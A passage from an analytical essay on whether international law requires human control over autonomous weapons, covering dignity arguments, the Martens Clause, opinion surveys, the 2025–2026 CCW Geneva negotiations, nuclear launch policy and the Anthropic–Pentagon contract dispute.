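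Mines fail every test in the table. The ICRC notes that the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* describes them as rudimentary autonomous weapons. A defender of dignity can accept this and point out that most states have banned anti-personnel mines, but that ban was meant to protect civilians and does not cover anti-vehicle mines. Triana's 1907 protest against the "absent enemy" was much closer to an argument from dignity, but it did not succeed.

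*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* notes that supporters of a ban have not agreed on any property that all these weapons have, that nothing else has, and that always violates dignity. They don't strictly need the second condition, since a sound argument can also condemn some older weapons. But anyone who accepts such an argument has to decide what to do about artillery fired at night, which almost nobody proposes to ban.

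### Objections to the appeal to dignity

The term "human dignity" is itself a problem. Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, observes that it has succeeded in international politics because its content is open, which lets fierce opponents agree on it. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, sets out Birnbacher's objections to using the term in the debate over these weapons. He thinks campaigners use it so broadly that it covers all of morality or merely expresses revulsion. He would apply it only to individuals, never to the human species, and ties it to a short list of basic rights, including rights not to be severely humiliated or used merely as a means to other people's ends.

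Birnbacher then asks whose rights the weapon violates. He mostly sets soldiers aside, because they know what war involves and may be able to opt out. This overlooks conscripts, who often can't. He takes civilians more seriously, because people who live under unpredictable machines they cannot understand may suffer dread so intense that it violates their dignity, as torture does. But remotely piloted drones can cause the same dread, so the wrong lies in the suffering rather than in the absence of a person from the decision.

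Sharkey mentions a fair reply to part of this. Handing a decision to kill to a machine may, in each case, wrong the individual it kills, and one can argue this without any appeal to the dignity of the species. The reply still leaves open what the wrong consists of.

The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a blog post, considers two accounts of dignity, as Sharkey explains. If dignity is the worth people have because they can direct their own lives, any force that harms them violates it, whoever decides to use it. If dignity is a kind of noble rank that we now grant to everybody, death at the hands of a lesser thing might be an insult, as a duke might once have resented execution by a commoner. The second account would apply specifically to machines, but campaigners do not use it.

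Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons violate human dignity, but that other weapons do too, and that dignity is not the best argument against autonomous ones. She also finds the word too vague to show what should be ruled out. In her example, scientists threatened to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, and its president promised to avoid research "counter to human dignity", but nobody could tell from this which projects he would refuse. She prefers to argue that machines cannot tell civilians from combatants or judge proportionality, and she sees no good reason to expect that they will learn.

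*Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, by Rosert and Sauer, advises campaigners to do the opposite and put dignity before distinction. Sharkey's preferred argument may well persuade more governments while machines are poor at distinction, but it does not answer the test question, which assumes that the machine obeys every rule. If human control is an end in itself, the reason has to be something like dignity.

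*The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) disputes how critics of these weapons portray human soldiers. Some of these critics hold that killing is acceptable only if the killer can suffer for it and risks his own life. Many real soldiers do neither, and an artillery crew twenty miles back may feel very little. Stigler's story is famous because it is unusual. Heyns himself calls human compliance with the law "appallingly low". A surrendering man can hope that the soldier in front of him is kind but must also fear that the soldier is vengeful or terrified, and a machine would remove both possibilities.

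Facing a machine instead of a soldier might even improve a person's chances of survival. Heyns describes a ground robot that, because it has no life to protect, could move closer to an unknown person and shoot only if that person shot first. That person could sensibly prefer a machine that reliably holds its fire to a frightened soldier who might feel merciful.

The Harvard journal that published Heller's article later ran a symposium on it. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, took the critics' side, and Heller ended the exchange with *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). *Crimes of Dispassion* returns the charge of idealisation, arguing that the case for more humane killing by machine is itself too abstract. It also turns from the victims to the people who use the weapons, who, it argues, lose some of their moral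 restraint when killing becomes an authorised technical routine. This is plausible, and armies should worry about it. But it is a claim about the weapons' effects on people over time, so evidence could support or refute it, and the remedy might be to change the routine.

### What dignity may cost

Heyns acknowledges that following his rule might mean failing to save some lives. He compares it to the ban on torture, which human rights lawyers defend even where torture might save lives. He says the law should protect a dignified life, not bare survival.

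The comparison with torture makes the rule look stronger than it is. Torture inflicts a terrible harm that the state could not otherwise lawfully inflict. But the enemy may lawfully kill a soldier with or without an autonomous weapon, and Heyns acknowledges that the missile and the manner of death can be identical in both cases. Any extra wrong in being killed by a machine must be much smaller than the wrong of torture, so it should take less to outweigh it.

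Suppose an army has to fight its way through a village of 1,000 people. Ten villagers will die if soldiers choose every target, and six will die if autonomous weapons do. Nobody knows beforehand which villagers will die, so each faces a risk of 1% in the first case and 0.6% in the second. If they would all choose the lower risk, it is hard to see how the army respects their dignity by imposing the higher one. Enemy soldiers would not benefit from the use of autonomous weapons in the same way, since a more accurate weapon may kill more of them. The dignity argument for human control is therefore strongest for enemy soldiers, whom the law protects least.

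*Human Dignity and Autonomous Robotics* argues that dignity might count in favour of a machine that killed more precisely and therefore faster. Inaccurate weapons have often left people to die slowly and without medical care, in a condition that looks degrading to anyone who sees it.

Heyns denies that he is simply trading civilians' lives for soldiers' dignity. He argues that machines will still make mistakes for which nobody may be held accountable, and that the people in whose name they kill lose the chance to act as moral agents. He also fears that people will have less reason to prevent wars once machines do the fighting. That fear may be justified, but it would support human control only as a means to peace.

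### The right to life

Even if the moral argument succeeds, it does not become law by itself. One possible legal basis is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that forbids states to take life arbitrarily, in war as well as in peace. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that the law of armed conflict determines which killings are arbitrary during hostilities. On that approach, a weapon whose use complies with every existing rule of that law does not kill arbitrarily, so the covenant adds no further restriction.

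Heyns and Asaro try to get around this by reading a duty to deliberate into the word "arbitrary". Heyns compares an autonomous weapon to a mandatory death sentence, which human rights bodies condemn because the legislature has decided in advance that everyone in a certain category must die, leaving the judge nothing to consider. But a soldier in war can lawfully be attacked because of the category he belongs to. Heyns accepts that commanders may target people by status, so the individual hearing that a defendant receives has no equivalent on the battlefield.

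He also relies on a 2006 judgment in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down. The court found that this would violate the dignity of the people on board, however many lives it saved on the ground. The case shows that dignity can take precedence over saving more lives in at least one legal system. But the passengers had done nothing to make themselves targets. And a human minister with the facts in front of him would have given the order, so human deliberation was evidently not enough to respect their dignity.

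In its General Comment 36 of 2018, the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, said that autonomous weapons without human compassion and judgement raise difficult legal and ethical questions about the right to life. It concluded that states should not develop or use them unless it has been established that their use conforms with that right and with other international law. The weapon in the test question would have a good claim to meet that condition. The Committee's comments also do not bind states, though they carry weight as interpretation.

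The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights has gone further. In a general comment that Heyns quotes, it says that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets should be subject to "meaningful human control". The comment makes no exception for accurate machines, so this is close to a free-standing rule. The comment interprets the African Charter, which, unlike many human rights treaties, protects dignity as an explicit right. The Charter does not bind states outside Africa.

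### The Martens Clause

Campaigners often cite the Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague Conventions of 1899, because it explicitly mentions humanity and conscience. In Additional Protocol I, the clause bases protection where no treaty applies on established custom as well as on humanity and public conscience.

On the narrow reading, the Martens Clause is a reminder that customary law still applies where no treaty does. Humanity and conscience may explain why states adopt a custom or help to interpret an unclear rule, but a weapon is unlawful only if a treaty or custom forbids it. On the wide reading, humanity and conscience are themselves sources of law, so a weapon that offends them could be unlawful even if states had never agreed on a rule. The ICRC reports the disagreement without resolving it. The only point it treats as settled is that these ideas have driven states to negotiate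 new treaties, such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers.

The 1996 opinion is the closest thing to a test case. Britain told the Court that the Clause did not itself make nuclear weapons illegal, and that anyone who thought them illegal had to point to a customary rule. The judges called the Clause "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology" and said that it certainly still applied. But when they looked in treaties and custom for a rule banning nuclear weapons as such, they found none.

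The judges then split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided that using the weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict. The Court could not say whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. Judge Shahabuddeen dissented and defended something close to the wide reading.

The Court never formally chose between the readings, though the nuclear weapons case was probably as good a chance as it would get to say that public conscience alone could outlaw a weapon. Twenty-one years later, 122 states adopted a treaty that bans nuclear weapons and declares their use abhorrent to the dictates of public conscience. Public conscience seems to have motivated states to make this law, which binds only those that join the treaty.

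Human Rights Watch applied the Clause to autonomous weapons in its 2018 report *Heed the Call*. It argued that the Clause is relevant because no treaty deals specifically with these weapons. It took the principles of humanity to require humane treatment and respect for life and dignity. In its view, these call for compassion and for legal and ethical judgement, which machines lack. As evidence of public conscience, it cited opinion polls and the objections of scientists, religious leaders and governments. It concluded that fully autonomous weapons would meet neither standard and that states should ban them by treaty.

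Several steps are open to doubt. Ney would say that existing law leaves no gap to fill. The objection about artillery that applies to the argument from mercy also applies to the claim about compassion. The report also called for a new treaty, which is politically sensible but slightly at odds with the idea that the Clause already condemns the weapons.

By 2018 more than 30 states had spoken at the Geneva meetings about ethical concerns over letting machines make life-and-death decisions, or about the importance of the Clause. But these statements fall far short of accepting a legal prohibition, and the drafters of the 2026 Geneva text removed the words "ethical considerations".

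### What surveys show

On the wide reading it matters a good deal what the public thinks. The ICRC collected the early polls:

| Survey | People asked | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Moon and colleagues, 2011 | Not given | 81% against autonomous weapons and 10% in favour; for remotely controlled drones, 53% and 35% |
| Open Roboethics Initiative, 2015 | 1,000 in 49 countries | 67% would ban all types; 71% would rather their own forces used remote control |
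| Ipsos, 2017 | 11,500 in 25 countries | 56% against, 24% in favour |

Opposition is common but varies by country. In the Ipsos poll, it ranged from 69% in Russia to 31% in India, with China at 36% and the United States at 45%. The 2015 survey averaged only 20 people per country, too few to show much about opinion in any one nation. The 2011 figures include a useful comparison. More than half of those asked also rejected drones that a person controls, so only 28 of the 81 percentage points of opposition can be due to autonomy.

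These polls cannot show why people object. In the 2015 survey, 60% would rather be attacked by a remotely controlled weapon than by an autonomous one. That preference is consistent with Heyns's view, but also with a purely instrumental belief that machines make more mistakes, because respondents were not told that the two weapons were equally safe. The respondents in 2011 gave both kinds of reason, citing risks to civilians and the view that humans should always make life-or-death decisions.

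Researchers can isolate objections to autonomy itself only by holding the results constant. A 2017 survey at the Dutch defence ministry, which the ICRC also describes, came close to this by comparing autonomous weapons with human-operated drones that produced the same consequences. Lack of respect for human dignity was still one of the main objections. The ministry's military and civilian staff trusted the autonomous weapons less, yet rated the actions of both kinds of weapon as equally fair, which is odd if they thought that only the autonomous weapons wronged their victims.

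Experiments in the United States suggest that much of the public opposition to autonomous weapons depends on the circumstances. Michael Horowitz's *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016) reports two experiments examining the claim that public hostility makes these weapons illegal under the Martens Clause. Earlier polls had asked about the weapons without giving any context, whereas Horowitz varied the situation. People were significantly more willing to develop the weapons when told that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops.

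Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka came closer to the test question in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024). In an experiment with a large sample of Americans, they examined three possible reasons for opposing autonomous weapons: that the weapons are prone to accidents, that nobody would be responsible, and that automated killing is undignified. Attitudes depended significantly on how error-prone people thought the weapons were compared with human-operated ones. The researchers found only limited evidence that people who worried about dignity were more likely to oppose the weapons.

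These studies suggest that some people object to autonomy as such, but that most of the objection, at least among Americans, is about mistakes. If so, the public mostly agrees with Ney, even where it opposes the weapons. But respondents who were told that a machine was more accurate may not have believed it, in which case the experiments understate how much good evidence would change their minds.

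A poll could not prove a legal "dictate" of public conscience. Nobody has said what majority it would take, in how many countries, or for how long. Few people have thought much about autonomous weapons before being polled, and their answers change with the wording of the question. The ICRC, which takes the polls seriously, says that public opinion does not necessarily equal public conscience. Conscience suggests a conviction that people would keep even when it became inconvenient, but Horowitz's respondents changed their answers when their own side's troops were in danger. Polls are better evidence that voters would support a treaty.

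### A ban on weapons aimed at people

The argument from dignity applies mainly to weapons that select people as targets, rather than objects such as rockets, and it has most influenced actual proposals about those weapons. In 2018 the ICRC wrote that the combined ethical concerns might rule out anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The ICRC (2021) then recommended a ban on using autonomous weapons against people, for both ethical and legal reasons, and it still seeks that ban. Such a ban would have required armies to give up little at the time because, as far as the ICRC knew in 2018, even sentry guns that could identify a person still needed someone to authorise the shot remotely.

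The line between weapons aimed at people and weapons aimed at objects is clear, but dignity does not explain it very well. A munition that destroys an armoured personnel carrier may kill ten soldiers inside. Nobody chooses them or considers their lives, and they have no chance to surrender. The weapon does not detect them, so if it is wrong to reduce people to data, it seems worse to leave them out of the data. The ICRC recognises the problem and says that its concerns might also limit weapons aimed at objects, depending on the danger to people.

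One can defend the distinction between weapons that target people and weapons that target military equipment by appealing to what the designers intended, but this defence does not show that human control is what matters. Engineers who train a machine to attack the human form have made people its targets, whereas the crew of a carrier die because they are inside a military machine. Many people feel that difference, and a law may reasonably express it. But it is a judgement about the designers' attitude, and it would hold however closely a person supervised the weapon.

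The practical reasons for banning autonomous weapons that target people, but not those limited to armoured vehicles, are better than the argument from dignity. A soldier can stop being a lawful target much faster than an armoured carrier can, and a weapon limited to such vehicles will make fewer mistakes in a street full of pedestrians. A state can accept the ban for these reasons without settling what dignity means.

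Those reasons do not apply to a weapon that recognises every surrender and every civilian. Heyns would still have allowed some weapons aimed at people. He imagined a machine that enters a building to kill one enemy commander and spares the civilians around him. He thought human control might be meaningful there, because a person had picked the target and the machine would strike soon afterwards in a confined space. The ban would forbid that machine if it selected and attacked the commander on its own. Heyns might have accepted that restriction, since he thought a serious risk of misuse elsewhere could justify giving up a weapon that was acceptable in a particular case.

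## How states have written human control into the Geneva texts

The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single party can block any sentence. Any text they agree on about autonomous weapons has to be acceptable both to governments that share Ney's view of human control and to governments that want a rule requiring it. They have managed this mainly with wording that each side can interpret in its own way.

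### From "interaction" to "judgement and control"

In August 2019, three months after Ney's speech, the GGE agreed on eleven guiding principles. One was that "human-machine interaction", in various forms and at various stages of a weapon's life, should ensure that its use complies with the law. "Interaction" is a weak requirement, because a soldier interacts with a weapon by switching it on, and an engineer does so by testing it five years before that. In 2023 the group agreed that "control" was needed to uphold compliance, but did not specify that people had to exercise it.

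A fuller phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", gained support under Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) from 2024 to 2026. In a *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), a group of states noted "growing convergence" around the phrase. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of 18 December, devotes a paragraph to it, stating that such judgement and control "is needed to ensure" that states use these weapons, and limit their effects, as international law requires.

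The next paragraph of the draft set out how states should provide it:

- a person assesses the legal obligations, particularly for the functions that identify, select and engage targets
- users limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- the system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning
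- users can deactivate the weapon in time, or it destroys or disables itself
- the weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects

These measures were fairly concrete, but they were worded with "should". "Context-appropriate" also let the amount of control vary, much as "appropriate levels" does in the Pentagon's directive. According to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, In den Bosch himself asked delegations what the phrase meant. He asked whether people always had to exercise judgement and control when the weapon selected and engaged a target, or could sometimes do so beforehand. Delegations could support the phrase without answering him, which probably helped it to spread.

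The United States objected in 2025 that the phrase was new and that existing law did not require what it described. According to the Lieber Institute, several states at the March 2026 session wanted binding language requiring such judgement and control throughout a weapon's life. The United States proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

This alternative leaves out control. Good faith and care describe how a person behaves, so a commander could show both by studying her intelligence reports thoroughly and still launch a munition that nobody can recall or limit. Pakistan's delegate raised this problem in September, distinguishing care as a standard of conduct from capacity as an ability to act.

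The American objection was partly right, since no treaty on attacks contains the phrase. But the December draft presented judgement and control as something people need in order to obey the other rules, which is the necessary-condition view, and not as a separate rule. The Americans had more reason to worry that lawyers might later cite an agreed phrase about control as a standard in its own right. Norway, which liked the phrase, acknowledged that some governments thought it looked like a new legal standard.

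### Why the place of "human" mattered

At the group's last session, the chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". About thirty speakers spent the afternoon of 1 September 2026 discussing the four paragraphs around those words, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

In the original order, "human" describes both "control" and "judgement", but in the new order it describes only "judgement". Pakistan objected that a reader might think a machine could control itself. Egypt feared that a state could fit a safety device to the machine and claim to have complied, according to OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다* (2026), a Korean account by a campaigner who attended. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement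 delivered the same day, Human Rights Watch asked states to attach "human" to both words.

Their concern had some basis. The British delegate described human mechanisms as only one part of the controls that compliance may require. Finland observed that every weapon has a point after which people can no longer stop it, but that an autonomous weapon's own software might still abort the attack. Civilians would have good reason to want that kind of control, but it would not satisfy anyone who thinks a *person* must be able to call off the attack.

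Israel worried, conversely, that joining "judgement" and "control" into one concept would suggest continuous human control during an operation. It wanted the paragraph to require a lawful outcome and leave the decision process open. It also asked for wording to show that judgement and control are possible means of complying with the law, not a separate rule. Australia likewise called them a means rather than a distinct obligation. Both positions are nearly the same as Ney's. Denmark took a middle position. It accepted that the law has no explicit rule of human judgement and control, but held that users of autonomous weapons can comply with the law only with some human involvement.

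OhmyNews lists Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and China as supporters of the original order, and the United States, Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea as supporters of the new one. The order a state preferred did not reliably show how strict a rule it wanted. China wanted human control at the centre of the paragraph, but considered it too restrictive to list duration and geographical scope among the limits. The United States backed the new order, but complained that one of the draft's measures was too weak because it required only that people be able to limit a weapon's effects. It argued that people must actually limit those effects as far as the rules on attacks require.

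Almost no one asked for a person to approve every shot. The ICRC agreed with Ireland, Switzerland and France that the law requires control over a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily direct control over the weapon itself. Sri Lanka was stricter, calling indirect control a loophole that would let programming before a mission count as human control.

States argued longer over the next sentence of the chair's draft, which allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the anticipated effects that the weapon's use would be lawful. Pakistan thought this condition would let a commander satisfy the paragraph with an honest prediction before launch, even if she could not constrain the weapon afterwards. Israel thought the condition was too strict because it might require a human determination for each use.

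Ireland proposed that people must also remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore replied that nobody could do so in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway answered that Ireland was not asking for constant control, only that a person be able to apply a fresh judgement to the weapon whenever the law requires one. That seems a fair reading of the duty to call off attacks, but it would make it hard to justify using a munition over a town if nobody can reach it for six hours.

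### The wording of 4 September

Negotiators finished the report behind closed doors at about three in the morning on 5 September, but it is dated 4 September because the chair had stopped the clock. He told a later meeting that the report contains a requirement for control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript.

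The text therefore still put "control" first, but without its adjective. Ireland and Norway did secure an additional sentence, which OhmyNews quotes in English with an omission. It begins "Regardless of how control is exercised" and continues "human beings need to exercise judgement to determine those measures necessary" for compliance with the law of armed conflict, "and to implement such measures in practice".

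"Regardless of how control is exercised" leaves the form of control open. A person may watch the weapon, or set a timer and leave. "Human beings" then restores much of what the reversal removed, because a machine cannot make the judgment this sentence requires. People must judge "those measures necessary", which is a narrower task than in Norway's proposal, where they had to determine that using the weapon was lawful in the circumstances. For instance, the commander must decide whether she needs a smaller search area, but the sentence does not expressly require her to assess each strike.

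The final words about implementing the measures "in practice" address New Zealand's complaint, shared by the ICRC, that the draft required only a determination. If a commander decides that her munition needs a half-hour limit, she now has to set one. But the sentence does not include Ireland's requirement of a capacity to act throughout the operation. The campaigner in OhmyNews thinks the sentence increases commanders' responsibility by requiring them to plan for unexpected events and to be able to stop a drone when civilians appear. That is true where such an ability is necessary for compliance, but governments will continue to dispute when it is necessary.

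The report's wording makes control and human judgement necessary *for compliance*, so it gives no basis for saying that a commander who obeyed every other rule broke the law through lack of control alone. "Need" could mean two things here. It could describe present machines, in the way that a pilot needs a radio, and better machines could make it untrue. Or it could describe what compliance consists of, in the way that a valid will needs a signature. Israel can accept the first meaning, and the ICRC prefers something like the second. Under either, a state could use the weapon in the test question if a person first judged what precautions it called for and then took them.

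Negotiators also disagreed over word order in the definition. The definition excludes a weapon if people have chosen a specific target or, in the adopted wording, "the specific group of targets". The ICRC, Pakistan, Brazil, Austria, Norway and Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets". Pakistan feared that a state could describe everyone who fits a profile as a specific group, such as people in uniform carrying long objects, and so exclude the weapon from the definition.

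Shortly before the adoption, the chair recorded an understanding that largely answers this fear. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, he explained that the phrase means a grouping that the personnel themselves have determined, such as a particular formation. If the machine picks objects from within a category, the weapon still falls within the definition. A chair's explanation carries less weight than the text, but a government that relied on the reading Pakistan feared would have to explain why it had not objected to the chair's.

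### What the negotiators cut

Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening widely supported provisions. It says the final version no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»* (2026), summarising a Washington Post report, also describes the two governments' role as decisive. Austria told the later meeting that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental.

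The loss of the requirements for predictability and reliability probably matters most for human control. A commander cannot judge which limits a weapon needs if she does not know how it will behave. The ICRC had asked states in August to keep these requirements for that reason, along with the detailed measures on control. Part of the idea seems to have survived, because the chair's summary describes a requirement that people be able to understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects.

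Human Rights Watch also says the negotiators narrowed the text from all international law to the law of armed conflict, though the chair's phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict", is wider than that. Norway had said that a similar American proposal would still cover human rights law to the extent that it applies in war. But the added sentence on human judgement mentions only the law of armed conflict.

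Some deletions had more technical reasons. According to the United Nations transcript, on 3 September the chair removed a paragraph that Austria said covered manufacturing and other issues. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened states' existing duties. The chair left the matter for possible future negotiations.

### How the United States, Russia and Turkey explained the words

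On 1 September the American delegation named three measures it considers always necessary under the rules on attacks: people must use the weapon within a responsible chain of command, assess its anticipated effects, and take measures that limit civilian harm. It treated other steps, such as monitoring or deactivating the weapon or cancelling an engagement, as necessary only where feasible. For the point about command, it cited the group's 2019 report. By the delegation's account, that report states that human beings must apply distinction, proportionality and precautions through such a chain.

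This goes further than Ney's word "useful", because a state cannot drop a chain of command or an assessment by showing that its drones perform well without them. But the Americans derived all three measures from the rules on attacks, and on 3 September they said the text should state legal principles accurately and clearly mark anything that was not a legal principle.

Russia used the campaigners' term, "human control", at the September meeting. It said that such control is important in ensuring compliance, but that each state should decide on its forms and methods. It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and thought that autonomous weapons could have large humanitarian advantages.

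Just before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that it understood the references to control and human judgement as neither setting a new standard nor requiring constant direct control. It added that "must" in the text reflects only obligations each state already has, and that joining the consensus did not mean accepting the formulations as settled customary law. Turkey, like the United States, is not a party to Additional Protocol I.

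### What a free-standing rule would look like

States could write a free-standing rule that no one may use an autonomous weapon unless a person controls each attack. Early in 2026, a delegation asked for a similar ban on systems that do not allow meaningful human control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The ban would apply even to a weapon that had never hit the wrong target.

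In March 2023, the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea proposed draft articles on autonomous weapons. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* notes that the proposal used the Pentagon's definition of such a weapon. The articles would prohibit weapons that no one could use lawfully, such as those designed to attack civilians. They would regulate the rest through measures that help people follow existing rules, such as limits on targets, time and area.

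One of their prohibitions comes closer to addressing control. It bans weapons designed for engagements that the command using them would never be responsible for. An army could breach it without killing a civilian, but only with a very unusual weapon, because a command is normally responsible for whatever it launches.

| Text | Role of people | When a user falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles, 2019 | "Human-machine interaction" should ensure compliance | When interaction fails to secure a lawful use |
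| Six-state draft articles, 2023 | Measures help people apply existing rules | When the weapon or its use breaks those rules |
| Working draft, December 2025 | "Human judgement and control" is needed for compliance | When people have less of either than compliance needs |
| Adopted report, September 2026 | "Control and human judgement", with people choosing and taking the necessary measures | When nobody makes that judgement or acts on it |
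| One-line free-standing rule | A person controls each attack | Whenever that control is missing |

Only the last row would forbid the weapon in the test question however carefully its users had planned the attack.

The ICRC proposed a different kind of rule in August. It would ban autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the Ottawa Convention on mines. An army would breach this ban by using such a weapon even if every person it hit was a lawful target. But the breach would depend on the type of target rather than on a lack of supervision.

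Besides the difficulty of recognising surrender, the ICRC gave two reasons that concern use outside the battlefield. Police forces might acquire the weapons, although human rights law lets them use force only as a last resort, and so might armed groups or criminals. Both dangers would remain even if the machines identified people perfectly. The ICRC also asked states to restore a limit from earlier drafts, under which other autonomous weapons could target only objects that are military by nature.

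### The November conference

In September the group recommended that the Seventh Review Conference, the CCW's five-yearly meeting, endorse the group's text and decide how the work should continue. By then 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, including more than half of the CCW's parties (70). Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol.

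Support had also grown outside the CCW. In October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution. By the ICRC's count, 163 states used it to call for negotiating an instrument. Although the Assembly can pass resolutions by majority, it cannot impose a treaty on states that refuse to join.

The conference ended early on 21 November. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. The conference's president said some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree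 at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

The experts now have two years to prepare an instrument and recommend its legal nature, which could include a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC said that states had missed an opportunity. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the mandate commits the experts to preparing an instrument, but any single party can still prevent that instrument from becoming binding. States that lose patience could write a treaty elsewhere, as they did with anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, though the governments most likely to build autonomous weapons could then stay out.

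### What the September text can add to customary law

The September text is not binding, but it may help show what states believe the law requires. Customary law depends on that belief as well as on state practice. In 2018 the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, concluded that a resolution of an international organisation or conference cannot create a customary rule by itself, but can be evidence that a rule exists or help one to develop. If armies later do what the text describes and say that the law obliges them to, lawyers may eventually cite September 2026 as the time when states formulated the rule.

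The September text is good evidence that states think the legal duties governing attacks fall on people. The United States, Russia and China did not block it, and the American list of measures that are "always necessary" supports the same conclusion. But the text does little to show that states believe in a separate obligation of human control, because it ties control to compliance with other rules, and Israel, Australia and Turkey all said before its adoption that it created no such obligation.

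The October vote has a similar weakness as proof of existing law. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice accepted that General Assembly resolutions can be evidence of custom. But it found that the resolutions condemning nuclear weapons were not enough to establish it, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained. A resolution that calls on states to negotiate a rule also suggests, if anything, that the rule does not yet exist.

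Practice is also hard to interpret. An army may keep an operator watching its drones because it distrusts the software, because its generals want to keep control, or because its lawyers say the law requires it. Only the last reason counts towards customary law, and armies rarely publish their reasons. Ney had made the same point about precautions, which armed forces often take without believing the law requires them.

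The text may have more influence on how lawyers read existing treaties. Parties to Additional Protocol I could cite it in arguments about what Article 57 requires of "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A British or French court might find the governments' 2026 agreement that humans have to choose the necessary measures and carry them out persuasive. The text would be less persuasive on when humans must make that choice, because the negotiators left this open.

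### Human control over nuclear launches

American policy on human control of nuclear weapons is much firmer than anything the United States accepted in Geneva. In its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In the defence act for 2025, Congress endorsed the principle of positive human action in carrying out such decisions. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping of China affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

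The promise has no exception for a machine that proves more reliable than the officers it would replace. It is in form a fixed requirement of human control, so the United States evidently accepts such requirements in at least one field. The promise does not contradict Ney, because the government adopted it as policy and has not claimed that the law of armed conflict requires it.

The reasons for requiring human control can also be entirely instrumental. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. Nobody can run enough realistic trials of a nuclear war to learn how often software would make the same judgement, and one error could kill millions of people. Given that uncertainty, a government that cares only about results might sensibly adopt a fixed rule and refuse to consider exceptions.

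The nuclear policy still leaves the missile's flight to machines once the president has decided and crews have launched. A person also decides to launch a loitering munition, so the Pentagon could say it treats the two weapons alike in that respect. But the munition selects its own target after launch, while the missile's target is already fixed. The nuclear policy also covers actions that *inform* the decision, such as assessing a warning. Directive 3000.09 has no equally strict rule about the information behind an ordinary strike.

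### The dispute over "any lawful use"

In January 2026 a Pentagon strategy required contracts for AI services to include the words "any lawful use". Anthropic, whose Claude models the department was already using on classified networks, refused to drop the bans in its terms on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. After talks broke down in late February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Defense Secretary designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company challenged the designation in court.

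Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. The company's argument about weapons was therefore instrumental, since it was not claiming that a machine's decision to kill is wrong in itself. The Pentagon held that the law, not a supplier, should limit what the armed forces do. That position has some merit, because voters can remove a government but not a company's board.

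But "any lawful use" permits whatever the law does not forbid. If Ney is right that human control has no separate legal standing, a contract with those words allows the department to have a model control a weapon that nobody supervises, as long as the attacks meet the existing rules. If states had adopted a separate rule requiring human control, and that rule bound the United States, the same words would have excluded that weapon, and Anthropic's limit would have added little. The company was trying to get a restriction into a contract that governments had not agreed to in Geneva.

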